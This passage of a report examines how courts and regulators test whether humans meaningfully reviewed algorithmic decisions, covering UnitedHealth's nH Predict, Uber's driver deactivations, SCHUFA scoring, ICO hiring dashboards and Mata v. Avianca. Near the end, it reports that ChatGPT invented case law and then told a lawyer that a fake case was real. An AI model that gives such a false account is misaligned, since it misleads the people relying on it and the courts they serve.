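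**Performance and pay.** UnitedHealth agreed to produce documents showing that directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied. It objected to handing over the coordinators' performance measures because coordinators cannot deny coverage. But coordinators decide which cases a director sees. If managers penalised coordinators whose patients stayed longer than predicted, more cases would reach a director as soon as the predicted days ran out. Even if the director read every file carefully, the forecast would still have influenced who lost coverage. The performance measures could therefore show pressure on the process without showing that any physician failed to engage.

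Disciplinary records showing that managers punished staff for departing from the forecast would support the plaintiffs' central allegation, but a lack of such records would do little to refute it. A UnitedHealth personnel manager stated under oath that disciplinary files generally leave out informal reprimands and the reasons for dismissals. A code may say only that a departure was "involuntary". The judge refused to order every employee's disciplinary file, saying that disclosure required a compelling reason. The coordinators and directors whose records she did order make up most of naviHealth's roughly 2,300 clinicians.

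The AI Review Board's papers could show whether anyone at UnitedHealth measured how often directors' decisions departed from the forecast. That figure would be some of the best evidence in the case, and if nobody measured it, UnitedHealth had less basis for assuming that its safeguard worked. The company argued, correctly, that breaking an internal AI policy would not break a contract with patients, but the papers could still help establish how physicians used the tool. Documents from government investigations could contain earlier explanations of that use, which the plaintiffs could compare with what UnitedHealth says now.

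With the reviewers' names, the plaintiffs' lawyers can question the people who made the decisions. A director may not remember a particular patient from 2022, but she can say whether she usually saw the forecast and what happened when she disagreed with it. UnitedHealth had offered records for a random sample of the proposed class. A random sample of 300 files would show how common a practice was to within about six percentage points. However, Elkins ordered only names and contact details and did not say how to choose the 300.

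UnitedHealth also objected to the work involved. It had already spent about $156,000 reviewing and producing documents, and had handed over nearly 55,000 pages. It estimated that collecting the personnel files of its current clinicians would take at least 2,300 hours, a little more than one person's working year. It also argued that several requests rested on a "faulty premise" because nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. Elkins answered that the parties could argue about that when the court considers the merits.

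### Denials before and after nH Predict

The best-known indirect evidence is a rise in denials. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. The plaintiffs cite it as showing that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. Axios (2024) reported the committee's finding that the rate increased every year as the insurer was introducing automated processes. Elkins cited the increase when she explained why UnitedHealth's earlier practices were relevant.

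If physicians apply the same criteria to similar patients, their denial rate should not change much from year to year. An increase to 2.6 times the original rate therefore needs an explanation, and nH Predict is a plausible one.

Stricter staff or new procedures could also have produced the increase, because naviHealth took over the reviews in the same month that UnitedHealth began using nH Predict. The Covid-19 pandemic changed who needed care in those years. The 2019 figure is also a poor baseline, because naviHealth was already at work for half of that year. The subcommittee studied requests for advance approval, according to the American Hospital Association's *Senate report scrutinizes Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials* (2024), whereas most of the plaintiffs' complaints concern coverage that ended during a stay.

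A comparison with other facilities could help to isolate the effect of the forecast. naviHealth also reviews requests for care in rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, but without using nH Predict. If denials rose just as steeply there, the forecast is probably not the main cause. If they rose only for nursing facilities, the forecast is much more likely to be the cause. But Elkins refused documents on policies and practices at those hospitals, because the plaintiffs had offered no evidence that changes there were relevant and UnitedHealth had shown that it did not use nH Predict there, even though that is why the comparison would be useful.

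Another test is to compare denial rates before and after May 2023, when naviHealth stopped running nH Predict reports for advance requests. If directors had been following the reports, denials might have fallen afterwards. An unchanged rate would support UnitedHealth's account. Changes in Medicare's rules or in the mix of patients could complicate this comparison too.

Proving that nH Predict caused the increase would not show whether physicians made the decisions. The tool could have brought more patients to a director's attention, or brought them sooner, and the director could still have read each file before denying coverage. The plaintiffs also allege that more than 80% of denials are overturned on appeal, a figure UnitedHealth disputes for its own denials. A successful appeal shows that a later reviewer disagreed, possibly with better documents, but the original physician may still have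 read the file.

### The case after September 2026

In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price set through a regulator. The plaintiffs, who claim that they overpaid for their insurance, objected in *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier.

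The court's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that Elkins allowed the change after a hearing on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. Three days later, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied the central allegations and noted that the court had not certified a class. If the new defence succeeds, UnitedHealth could defeat some or all of the claims without the court deciding whether its physicians did more than sign.

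## European courts: who must prove that a human took part

The patients suing Cigna and UnitedHealth could ask a judge to order the insurers to hand over internal files. Dutch civil procedure gives claimants no right that broad, so drivers who lost their Uber accounts went to court in Amsterdam knowing very little about how the company had decided. When neither side can show what a reviewer did, the outcome depends on which side had to prove it. A trial court in 2021 and an appeal court in 2023 reached opposite results for three of these drivers.

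### Uber's two reviewers

Uber accused four drivers in the UK and Portugal of fraud and closed their accounts. It told each driver that the decision was final, according to *Uber judgment*, an article by the law firm BDK Advokati. The drivers argued that software had made the decisions without meaningful human intervention, contrary to Article 22 of the GDPR. They also relied on Article 15, which gives people access to their own data and, when a decision about them is solely automated, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

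Uber answered that people had made the decisions. Its software looked for signs of fraud, and staff on its Operational Risk team investigated them. Uber deactivated a driver only after two members of the team agreed to it, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling. The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account and held that the decisions were not solely automated. Uber's software could also temporarily block a driver's access without human involvement, but the court considered such a block too brief to have the significant effects that Article 22 requires.

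As described, this process was stricter than Cigna's, in which one doctor could sign a batch of denials. But requiring two people to agree does not show what either of them read, and two people who approve every case without reviewing it will always agree. The drivers could not easily contradict Uber's description because any records of the investigations belonged to Uber.

### What the appeal court found missing

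On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for three of the four drivers. *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a case note on the ruling (Metikoš, 2023), sets out the standard in the European data-protection authorities' guidelines. Human intervention must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

Uber told the court that one or more members of the Risk team, based in Krakow, had investigated each case manually after a fraud signal. The court held that Uber had not shown this to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", as WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports. The summary describes several gaps in Uber's evidence:

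- Nobody at Uber had been in personal contact with the drivers before closing their accounts, or had heard their side in any other way.
- Uber could not give an example of another driver whom the Risk team had contacted after a warning and a temporary block, and whose case it had then decided on the basis of that conversation.
- Uber could not say how many such cases there had been.

The remaining driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed him before deactivating his account, and he did not dispute this. According to BDK Advokati, the court found that the interview made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible. The four cases are close to a natural experiment, because the company and its stated procedure were the same and the court's conclusion depended on whether someone at Uber had spoken to the driver.

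A conversation with the driver is useful evidence because he can confirm or deny that it happened, whereas only Uber can say what its staff did in Krakow. The driver may also supply facts that the software never had, such as a road closure that explains a strange route. A decision that mentions the closure is good evidence of engagement.

But an interview does not prove engagement, because the interviewer may have made up her mind beforehand. An investigator can also engage with the evidence without calling the driver, for example by spending an hour comparing his trip records with location data. Fraud investigators may have good reasons for not warning a suspect. If Uber's staff worked that way, their case notes would have been the obvious evidence to show the court. The ruling did not require Uber to prove that anyone had weighed the evidence well, and for the driver Uber had interviewed,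 an undisputed statement was enough.

The same courts also heard claims against Ola, another ride-hailing company, which automatically deducted money from drivers' earnings. In 2021 the District Court classified these deductions as automated decisions, according to *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU. The court ordered Ola to explain the logic behind the deductions, the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021).

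The cases differed because Ola, in explaining the deductions, did not say that a person had reviewed them first, so the drivers had no claim of human review to rebut. Uber had described a review in general terms, which in 2021 was enough to avoid the duty to explain, but the appeal ruling made such a description much less useful.

### Who has to prove it

After the 2021 rulings, the drivers' organisations complained that drivers had to prove they were subject to automated decisions before they could demand transparency, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. This requirement is close to circular, because the drivers had to establish how Uber had made its decisions before they were entitled to that same information.

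The Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the right to an explanation under Article 15 is limited to solely automated decisions. Metikoš argues that the text also allows a wider reading, which the Austrian regulator adopted in 2020, and points out that an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. Under the court's reading, a company that establishes meaningful human involvement does not have to explain the algorithm under Article 15. Companies therefore have a strong reason to claim that someone reviewed the output, and whether that claim succeeds depends on how much proof a court demands.

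The appeal court treated Uber's lack of evidence differently than the lower court had. In Dutch civil cases, the party that relies on a fact normally has to prove it. The appeal ruling may have partly reversed that burden, a possibility raised in lecture slides published on Zwenneblog (2023), a Leiden University law blog. Or it may have left the burden with the drivers but required Uber, which had the information, to support its denial with specific facts. Dutch courts can impose such a duty, and when the party with the information says too little, they can treat the other side's claim as insufficiently disputed.

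Both readings explain why Uber lost, but they would lead to different results if it had produced slightly more evidence. Suppose Uber had submitted notes by two investigators that were too brief to show whether either had examined the trips. If Uber had the burden of proof, it would lose, because the notes would not prove that either investigator had done so. If it only had to give specific facts, the notes might be enough, and the drivers would then have to prove that the review was symbolic. The benefits office would also lose if it had the burden of proof and could show only the caseworker's log line.

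There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the company. It can record reviews as they happen, at little cost, while a driver cannot record what reviewers do in Krakow. The GDPR also makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply with its basic principles. The main argument against this is that an honest company may lose because it kept poor records. A company may also improve its paperwork without improving its reviews, for example by adding a text box that staff fill with the same sentence every time.

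In a separate case in April 2021, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers, holding that the company had based its decisions to dismiss them "solely on automated processing, including profiling", according to Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*. Uber did not appear, so the court gave a default judgment without hearing the company's side. The ruling is therefore weak evidence about how Uber made those decisions.

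Uber also argued on appeal that an explanation would expose trade secrets. The Court of Appeal ruled that withholding everything was neither proportionate nor necessary, and ordered Uber to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their relative weight at an aggregate level. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not complied for two drivers. By then Uber owed them €584,000, or 146 days of penalties at €4,000 a day, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. The union says that Uber had supplied more information only about its human review and had argued again that the decisions were not automated. The judge rejected this argument because the Court of Appeal had already settled the question, so the new information came too late.

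### A regulator with access to the records

The GDPR lets regulators demand information from companies and inspect their systems, so they do not have to rely on what a company chooses to tell a court. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022 and for failing to inform them adequately. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, reports that complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation and that Uber has since stopped the violations and appealed against the fine.

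The authority's finding covered temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. It found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL. It also found that the decisions significantly affected drivers, who could not earn money through Uber while it blocked their accounts. In 2021, the District Court had taken a different view of temporary blocks.

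Uber told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never closed such accounts permanently without human review, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber also denied ever automating permanent deactivations, and said it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number matters for the size of the fine, but it is not evidence that anyone reviewed those cases.

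Proving that no human took part is easier than proving that a human's involvement was only symbolic. If an account is blocked as soon as the software raises a flag, and the process contains no step for a person, the system's design is enough to prove it. The fine is therefore weak evidence about the reviews in Krakow, which Uber says came before permanent deactivations for fraud. A collective action brought in the Netherlands in 2026 also avoids the problem of symbolic review, because the claimants allege that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides with no human intervention, according to Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*.

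### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The EU Court of Justice's December 2023 ruling in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, C-634/21, can make the reviewer's conduct much less important. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates a score for the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells it to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

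The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the applicant's score is too low.

The Court was concerned that splitting the process between two companies would leave a gap in the law's protection. SCHUFA knew how it had produced the score but could say that it had not made the decision, while the bank had made the decision but could not explain the score. An applicant could ask both companies and get no explanation from either, even though the score had in practice determined the decision.

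The ruling changes which evidence is relevant. The Uber case concerned what a few people had done before closing particular accounts, whereas the issue under *SCHUFA* is how closely lenders' decisions follow the scores, which requires data about many applicants. Suppose a loan officer spends ten minutes reading every application and then refuses everyone with a score below 600. A log of her work might look excellent, but proof of her engagement would not necessarily help SCHUFA, because the score still determines who gets a loan.

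The Court did not define "strongly" and left national courts to apply the test. It is also unclear how far the ruling extends to a company that both calculates a score and acts on it. The concern about a gap between two companies is weaker there, because one company holds all the information. But a low score harms an applicant in the same way whoever calculates it. Eight months before *SCHUFA*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already treated the calculation of fraud probability scores for drivers as automated decision-making.

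The Court of Justice returned to the subject in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that a person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Providing a complex formula is not enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the outcome may be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

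Several later rulings also concern automated credit checks. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Austria's data-protection authority found automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22. Two months later, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that had run automated credit checks before visiting customers' sites.

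### Override rates in Poland and Spain

The override rate is the simplest measure of how closely decisions follow an output. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, the software assigned a profile, and the clerk could change it. Researchers reported that clerks changed fewer than 1% of profiles. The government abolished the system in 2019, after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis.

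In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that someone who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the software assigns a risk level, and the level determines how much protection the police provide. The Eticas Foundation reported in a 2022 external audit that officers kept the software's assessment in about 95% of cases. Officers could raise the risk level but not lower it, so that figure would count an officer as agreeing even if she thought the level was too high.

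A low override rate, like a run of approvals, can come from rubber-stamping or from careful staff using an accurate tool. The table shows the share of errors staff would have caught at different error rates for the tool, if every change they made corrected an error.

| If the tool was wrong in | Polish clerks caught | Spanish officers caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of cases | Under 100% of errors | Not possible, as they changed more than this |
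| 5% of cases | Under 20% of errors | About all errors |
| 10% of cases | Under 10% of errors | About half |
| 20% of cases | Under 5% of errors | About a quarter |

In Spain, officers could correct the software only when it set the risk too low, so only those errors are relevant. The Polish figure is more worrying. The clerks could have caught at least half of the errors only if the software was wrong in fewer than 2% of cases, which is a demanding standard for a short interview about someone's job prospects.

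The error rates are hard to establish. The Polish profiles divided people into administrative categories, and no later event could show conclusively that someone had belonged in a different one. In Spain, a later attack suggests that a low risk level was wrong, but the absence of an attack does not show that a high level was wrong, because the police may have prevented an attack by protecting the victim.

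In draft guidance published in March 2025, the Dutch data-protection authority said that reviewers must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land. The guidance does not set a minimum override rate. This is more sensible than a quota, which staff could meet by changing correct outputs. But a regulator cannot tell from the override rate alone how often an override was warranted.

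The same problem affects the test in *SCHUFA*. Suppose a bank refuses 95% of applicants with low scores and 10% of those with high scores. The bank may be following the score, or its staff may be judging each application independently, using the same income and debts that the score reflects.

Comparing applicants on either side of a cut-off could separate these explanations. If the bank treats 600 as the minimum, loan officers who judged applicants independently would still refuse those who score 599 and 601 at similar rates, because the two groups are almost equally likely to repay. If the bank refuses 90% at 599 and 20% at 601, the difference almost certainly comes from the score, however accurate it is. Researchers could make the same comparison for any system that converts points into categories. But they would need many people's scores and outcomes, and an applicant who has been refused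 a loan has only her own.

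## Hiring dashboards and the UK regulator

Like the refused borrower, a rejected job applicant knows only her own result. A regulator can ask many employers how they treat everyone who applies. In 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data-protection regulator, contacted 37 employers that seemed likely to use automated recruitment tools and asked how far people took part in the decisions.

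The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026, reports that most of the employers believed that people made the decisions and that the tools only supported them. The ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 were probably letting the tools decide.

### How the ICO gathered its evidence

According to the ICO's *Introduction* to the report, staff found employers through web searches and through case studies on the websites of more than ten companies that sell recruitment tools. They looked for signs of automated decisions in the employers' privacy notices and careers pages, then chose employers to cover a range of sectors, tools and recruitment stages. Sixteen employers met the ICO by video and 21 corresponded with it by email. Some employers demonstrated their tools, and the ICO received privacy notices, risk assessments and records of data processing.

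The ICO's *Key findings* explains that employers mostly used the tools early in hiring, for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate roles where a CV reveals little. The tools scored written applications, psychometric tests, behaviour games and interview answers.

The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO describes the exercise as neither an audit nor an investigation. The ICO's list of documents does not include logs of the files that managers opened, so the findings about managers' behaviour seem to rest on what employers said, showed and wrote. But an employer defending its process has little reason to exaggerate how often managers ignore low scorers, so its admission that they do is fairly good evidence.

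The inquiry is much weaker evidence of how common the problem is. The ICO chose employers it already suspected of automating, so 16 out of 37 is not an estimate for the whole country. The inquiry also names no employer or tool, so outsiders cannot check its assessments.

### Red, amber and green

Employers generally told the ICO that they required managers to review scores on a dashboard and select candidates by hand. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

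In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool scores each candidate red, amber or green and gives a manager the score with a copy of the candidate's answers. She was trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the greens, may review some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classifies the rejections of red candidates as solely automated decisions, even though a person made them.

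For each red candidate, the manager had access to the file, probably opened something on the screen, and made the decision with the authority to decide differently. Only engagement was missing. The employer could produce a permission list, her training record and a log of her clicks, but these could look the same for a green candidate whose answers she had read closely.

Totals could make her work look better than it was. Suppose she has 1,000 candidates and divides her time like this:

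| Score | Candidates | Time on each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 100 | 10 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
| Amber | 300 | 1 minute | 300 minutes |
| Red | 600 | 2 seconds | 20 minutes |

Her average is 79 seconds per candidate, 66 times the figure reported for Cigna's doctors, but she spent two seconds each on six in ten candidates. A high average therefore does not show that every candidate received a careful review.

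Her override rate could mislead in the same way. If the tool recommends interviewing every green candidate and she turns down 40 of them after reading their answers, she has overridden it in 4% of all cases, the same rate as the careful reviewer in the earlier example, who caught 80% of the errors. But all 40 overrides concern green candidates, and red candidates gain nothing from them.

Evidence that the manager reviewed the green candidates does not show that she reviewed the red ones, because the score determines who gets her attention. If she read a random half of the files, each candidate would have an even chance of a proper review, but here the red candidates, who are the most likely to complain, have almost no chance. An auditor who checked the files of 20 successful candidates would find a careful review in every one, and would discover the problem only by checking rejected candidates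 separately.

An employer that claims human review therefore has to show that it took place for the particular candidate. The ICO likewise expects meaningful involvement "in each decision about each candidate". It contrasts the red, amber and green case with a recruiter who reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, considers other material such as CVs, and then decides whether to progress or reject each person.

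Neglecting low scorers also hides the tool's mistakes. Employers told the ICO that automation had shortened hiring, brought better-performing candidates to the final stages and improved retention. The last two benefits concern people who passed the filter. An employer that never looks at red candidates cannot tell how many of them would have done well, and the ICO did not study outcomes. Interviewing a small random sample of red candidates would give the employer some idea.

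Employers' general statements about oversight are a poor substitute for this kind of check. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the costs and benefits of its new guidance, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check automated outputs and 2% reported no oversight. It also reports that 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024, and infers that true use is low because many systems retain some human involvement. The recruitment inquiry suggests another explanation, that organisations count a dashboard as human involvement.

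### Four candidates in one process

The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* gives examples of typical recruitment processes. Together, they show how candidates for the same job can end up in different legal positions.

| Candidate | How the employer decides | Solely automated decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks a mandatory requirement, such as the right to work in the UK | Software rejects anyone who answers "no" | No, because software only applies a rule that a person set |
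| Scores below the pass mark | Software sends a rejection email | Yes |
| Passes, but ranks too low for an interview | A manager rejects by hand without considering every application | Yes |
| Has a face-to-face interview | A manager appoints or rejects on the basis of the interview | No |

The third row is the most open to challenge. Hiring is comparative, so a manager who finds enough strong candidates near the top has a reason to stop reading. Recruiters could do the same with paper applications, and might reject the applicants at the bottom of the pile without reading their letters. On this view, the ICO expects more of employers that use software than of those that do not.

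A pile of paper applications may be in no particular order, whereas the tool ranks candidates by its own assessment. If a manager reads only the top 50, the ranking determines which candidates are rejected unread. That is a reason to treat those rejections as automated, though it does not make the paper process fairer to candidates whose applications go unread.

The first row raises another difficulty, because a person also set the pass mark in the second row. The ICO distinguishes the two on the basis that a fit score evaluates the candidate, whereas checking a yes-or-no requirement does not. The provisions therefore cover the more sophisticated assessment but not the crude rule, even if both reject the same person within a second.

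### The test in Article 22A

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on automated decisions in the UK's version of the GDPR. Articles 22A to 22D replaced the old Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. As before, the rules cover only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and recruitment decisions are likely to qualify.

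The statute therefore settles that a token human role is not enough, which the ICO says its guidance had long made clear. An early version of this view appears in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), which says that decisions may effectively count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. A high rate of agreement alone would not make them so.

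The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), lists what a meaningful reviewer should do or have:

- She assesses the decision at a point where she can affect the outcome.
- She has the ability to influence the outcome.
- She has the discretion and authority to alter the decision.
- She has the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
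- She takes into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO says the list is not exhaustive and that the reviewer should apply it to every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. An employer that checks a random 5% of rejections may learn a good deal about the tool's accuracy, but it has no evidence that anyone reviewed the other 95%.

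Review must also come before the employer applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. Designing the system doesn't count as review, because it happens long before anyone makes a decision about a particular person. This matters for an argument like Cigna's, that experts had already exercised their judgement when they wrote the rules. In recruitment, managers often choose which traits a tool should reward and how much weight to give them, but the ICO does not accept that as involvement in a later decision about a candidate.

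The draft tells organisations to "keep a record of how the human was involved in the decision". That sentence does not prescribe the form of the record, so a tick beside "human reviewed" might seem to meet it. In one of the draft's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager issues a warning after reviewing the attendance data. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, which seems right if the review happened. But the example assumes that it did, which is the hardest point to prove, and an employee who disputed the warning would ask how the employer knows.

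The final guidance does not appear to be out. According to Mondaq's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice*, the consultation closed on 29 May 2026 and the ICO indicated that final guidance would follow that summer. On 30 September a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). The regulator's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), is dated 13 November and still lists "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products" among its next steps.

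A separate statutory code on AI and automated decisions is in preparation, but Mondaq does not expect it to take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, which would give it more legal force than the guidance. For now, the binding law is Article 22A, and the list of criteria shows how the regulator interprets it.

### California's definition

In 2025, California adopted a similar test in rules on automated decisions under its consumer privacy law. Human involvement requires that the person making the decision know how to interpret the tool's output, review it along with other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The table compares the two tests and shows which parts an employer can document before any candidate applies.

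| Element | UK draft guidance | California | Can the employer document it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Training and qualifications to understand the system | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Mostly, with training records and tests |
| Authority | Can influence and alter the decision | Can make or change the decision | Mostly, with job descriptions and system permissions |
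| Review | Assesses the decision and considers the relevant data | Analyses the output and other relevant information | No, only case by case |
| Timing | Before the decision takes effect | Not a separate element | Partly, with a procedure that time stamps can confirm |

The documents for the first two rows take little work to produce because one set covers every candidate. An employer can train a manager and give her an override button just once. But because the documents are the same for every candidate, they can't show whether she read a particular candidate's answers. The manager in the ICO's case study would pass on competence and authority for every red candidate, whether or not she had read their answers.

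Even competence and authority are not entirely settled beforehand. A manager may have the power to promote any red candidate but face criticism whenever she does. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case allege a similar constraint, that staff could not depart from the forecast. The manager may also have 1,000 files to review in a four-hour afternoon, which leaves about 14 seconds for each, too little time to find out when to use her authority.

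California's wording seems stricter on one point, because it requires the reviewer to consider other relevant information. A manager who studied only the dashboard scores, however carefully, would not have done that. In the UK, the reviewer should consider the data and factors behind the decision, and a candidate's answers to the tool's questions might be enough. Someone who looked only at a colour would probably fail in both places.

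California also requires that the reviewer be able to change the decision based on her analysis. An employer therefore could not prove human involvement by showing that one person read the material and a manager had authority to change the decision, unless the manager had also analysed the material herself.

### The case for letting the software decide

In one of the ICO's examples, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. If a recruiter spent five minutes on each, the first review would take 833 hours, or almost 21 weeks at 40 hours a week. Generative AI adds to the load by making applications easier to produce. The ICO acknowledges that automation necessarily reduces human involvement, since employers buy these tools to save labour.

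Human review is not always better for candidates. DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) cites faster hiring and potentially less human bias as benefits of automation. The ICO's public research found that people accept that automation can make choices fairer and more consistent, but worry that it could introduce new biases. A recruiter tired from reading thousands of applications may well be less consistent than a tool, though a biased tool applies the same bias to every application.

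UK employers don't have to claim human review. They may instead accept that the decision is automated and apply the safeguards in Article 22C. Pannone Corporate's *Making automated decisions during recruitment* lists four: candidates must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under the old Article 22, an employer also had to meet one of three exceptions, such as explicit consent. Now almost any of the usual legal grounds for processing personal data is enough, although strict conditions still apply to special categories such as health data.

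Reviewing rejections only on request could take much less time. Suppose 5% of the 9,900 rejected candidates asked for a human review, the share of people Cigna expected to appeal. At 20 minutes each, those 495 reviews would take 165 hours, about a fifth of the time needed to read every application for five minutes. The employer could also concentrate on people who had something specific to add.

An employer that admits to automation can also prove its claim more easily, because system records can show that software scored a candidate and sent an email. It has less reason to create records of reviews that nobody carried out.

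The saving depends partly on candidates not using their rights, and they cannot use rights they do not know about. The ICO found that most of the privacy information it reviewed was too vague. Employers had not put the required safeguards in place because they mistakenly believed that people were making the decisions, although many had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision. All 16 employers that the ICO identified agreed to act on its recommendations. The ICO gave them a deadline and asked for further information to show that they had made the changes.

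A candidate who asks for human intervention needs a real review, so the employer again has to show that someone engaged with her case, but this time the evidence can be better. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that, under the draft guidance, the employer must give her information about the outcome in her case and cannot simply repeat its privacy notice. She can then point to something specific, such as a qualification that the tool overlooked. A reply that deals with the qualification is evidence that a person considered it, unlike a standard paragraph that adds nothing to the first rejection.

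## Court papers with invented citations

Anyone can look up a case that a lawyer cites in court, whereas a rejected job applicant cannot see how long a manager looked at her answers. Generative AI tools sometimes cite judgments that no court ever gave, with plausible names, dates and reference numbers. Lawyers and engineers call these hallucinations. If one appears in a filing, nobody read the cited judgment, even if a lawyer signed the filing, because the judgment does not exist. The filing itself is the evidence, so a court does not need a log of what the lawyer did before signing.

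An invented case is also stronger evidence of inadequate review than an approved error in the benefits-office example. Even a careful reviewer could miss that error, but a lawyer who tries to open a case that does not exist will almost certainly notice.

### Mata v. Avianca

The first prominent example came from New York in 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart hit his knee during a flight, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late. His lawyers filed a response on 1 March that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Judge Castel's sanctions ruling in *Mata v. Avianca* describes how two lawyers had divided the work.

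Steven Schwartz did the research and wrote the document. He was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it, declaring under penalty of perjury that it was true. LoDuca testified that he had read it for "flow" and large grammatical errors. He had not read any of the cited cases or asked Schwartz about the research, because he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years. A log of LoDuca's screen might have shown a careful reading, even though he had checked only the prose.

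Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. The judge also searched for the cases, then ordered LoDuca to produce nine of the decisions. Anyone who had read them should have been able to do this easily, but Schwartz collected excerpts that ChatGPT had written and drafted an affidavit that attributed them to an unnamed "online database". LoDuca looked the affidavit over and signed it under oath. It attached eight of the nine decisions, six of which were invented.

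The second filing is more damaging to LoDuca. In March he had not opened the sources, but in April the supposed opinions were attached to his own affidavit, and reading them for a few minutes would have raised doubts. "Varghese" begins as a claim over one man's death and becomes another man's complaint about an overbooked flight from Bangkok, and "Petersen" cites itself as precedent.

Schwartz's conduct is harder to classify because he did try to check. He admitted that he had looked for "Varghese", failed to find it and said nothing. His testimony left unclear whether he searched before the first filing or only before the second. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it replied that "Varghese" does "indeed exist". This was not an independent check, because ChatGPT had invented the case. An invented citation therefore proves that nobody read the source, but someone may have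 looked for it and ignored the result.

An invented citation is also weak evidence of how well the lawyers knew the rest of their material. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm against sanctions accidentally listed three of the fake cases in their own brief's table of authorities, and soon corrected it. They knew the cases were fake, because the hearing was about them, but they had failed to check the table.

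Judge Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge whose name ChatGPT had put on a fake opinion. He said the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem when Avianca first raised it.

### Ayinde and the duty to check

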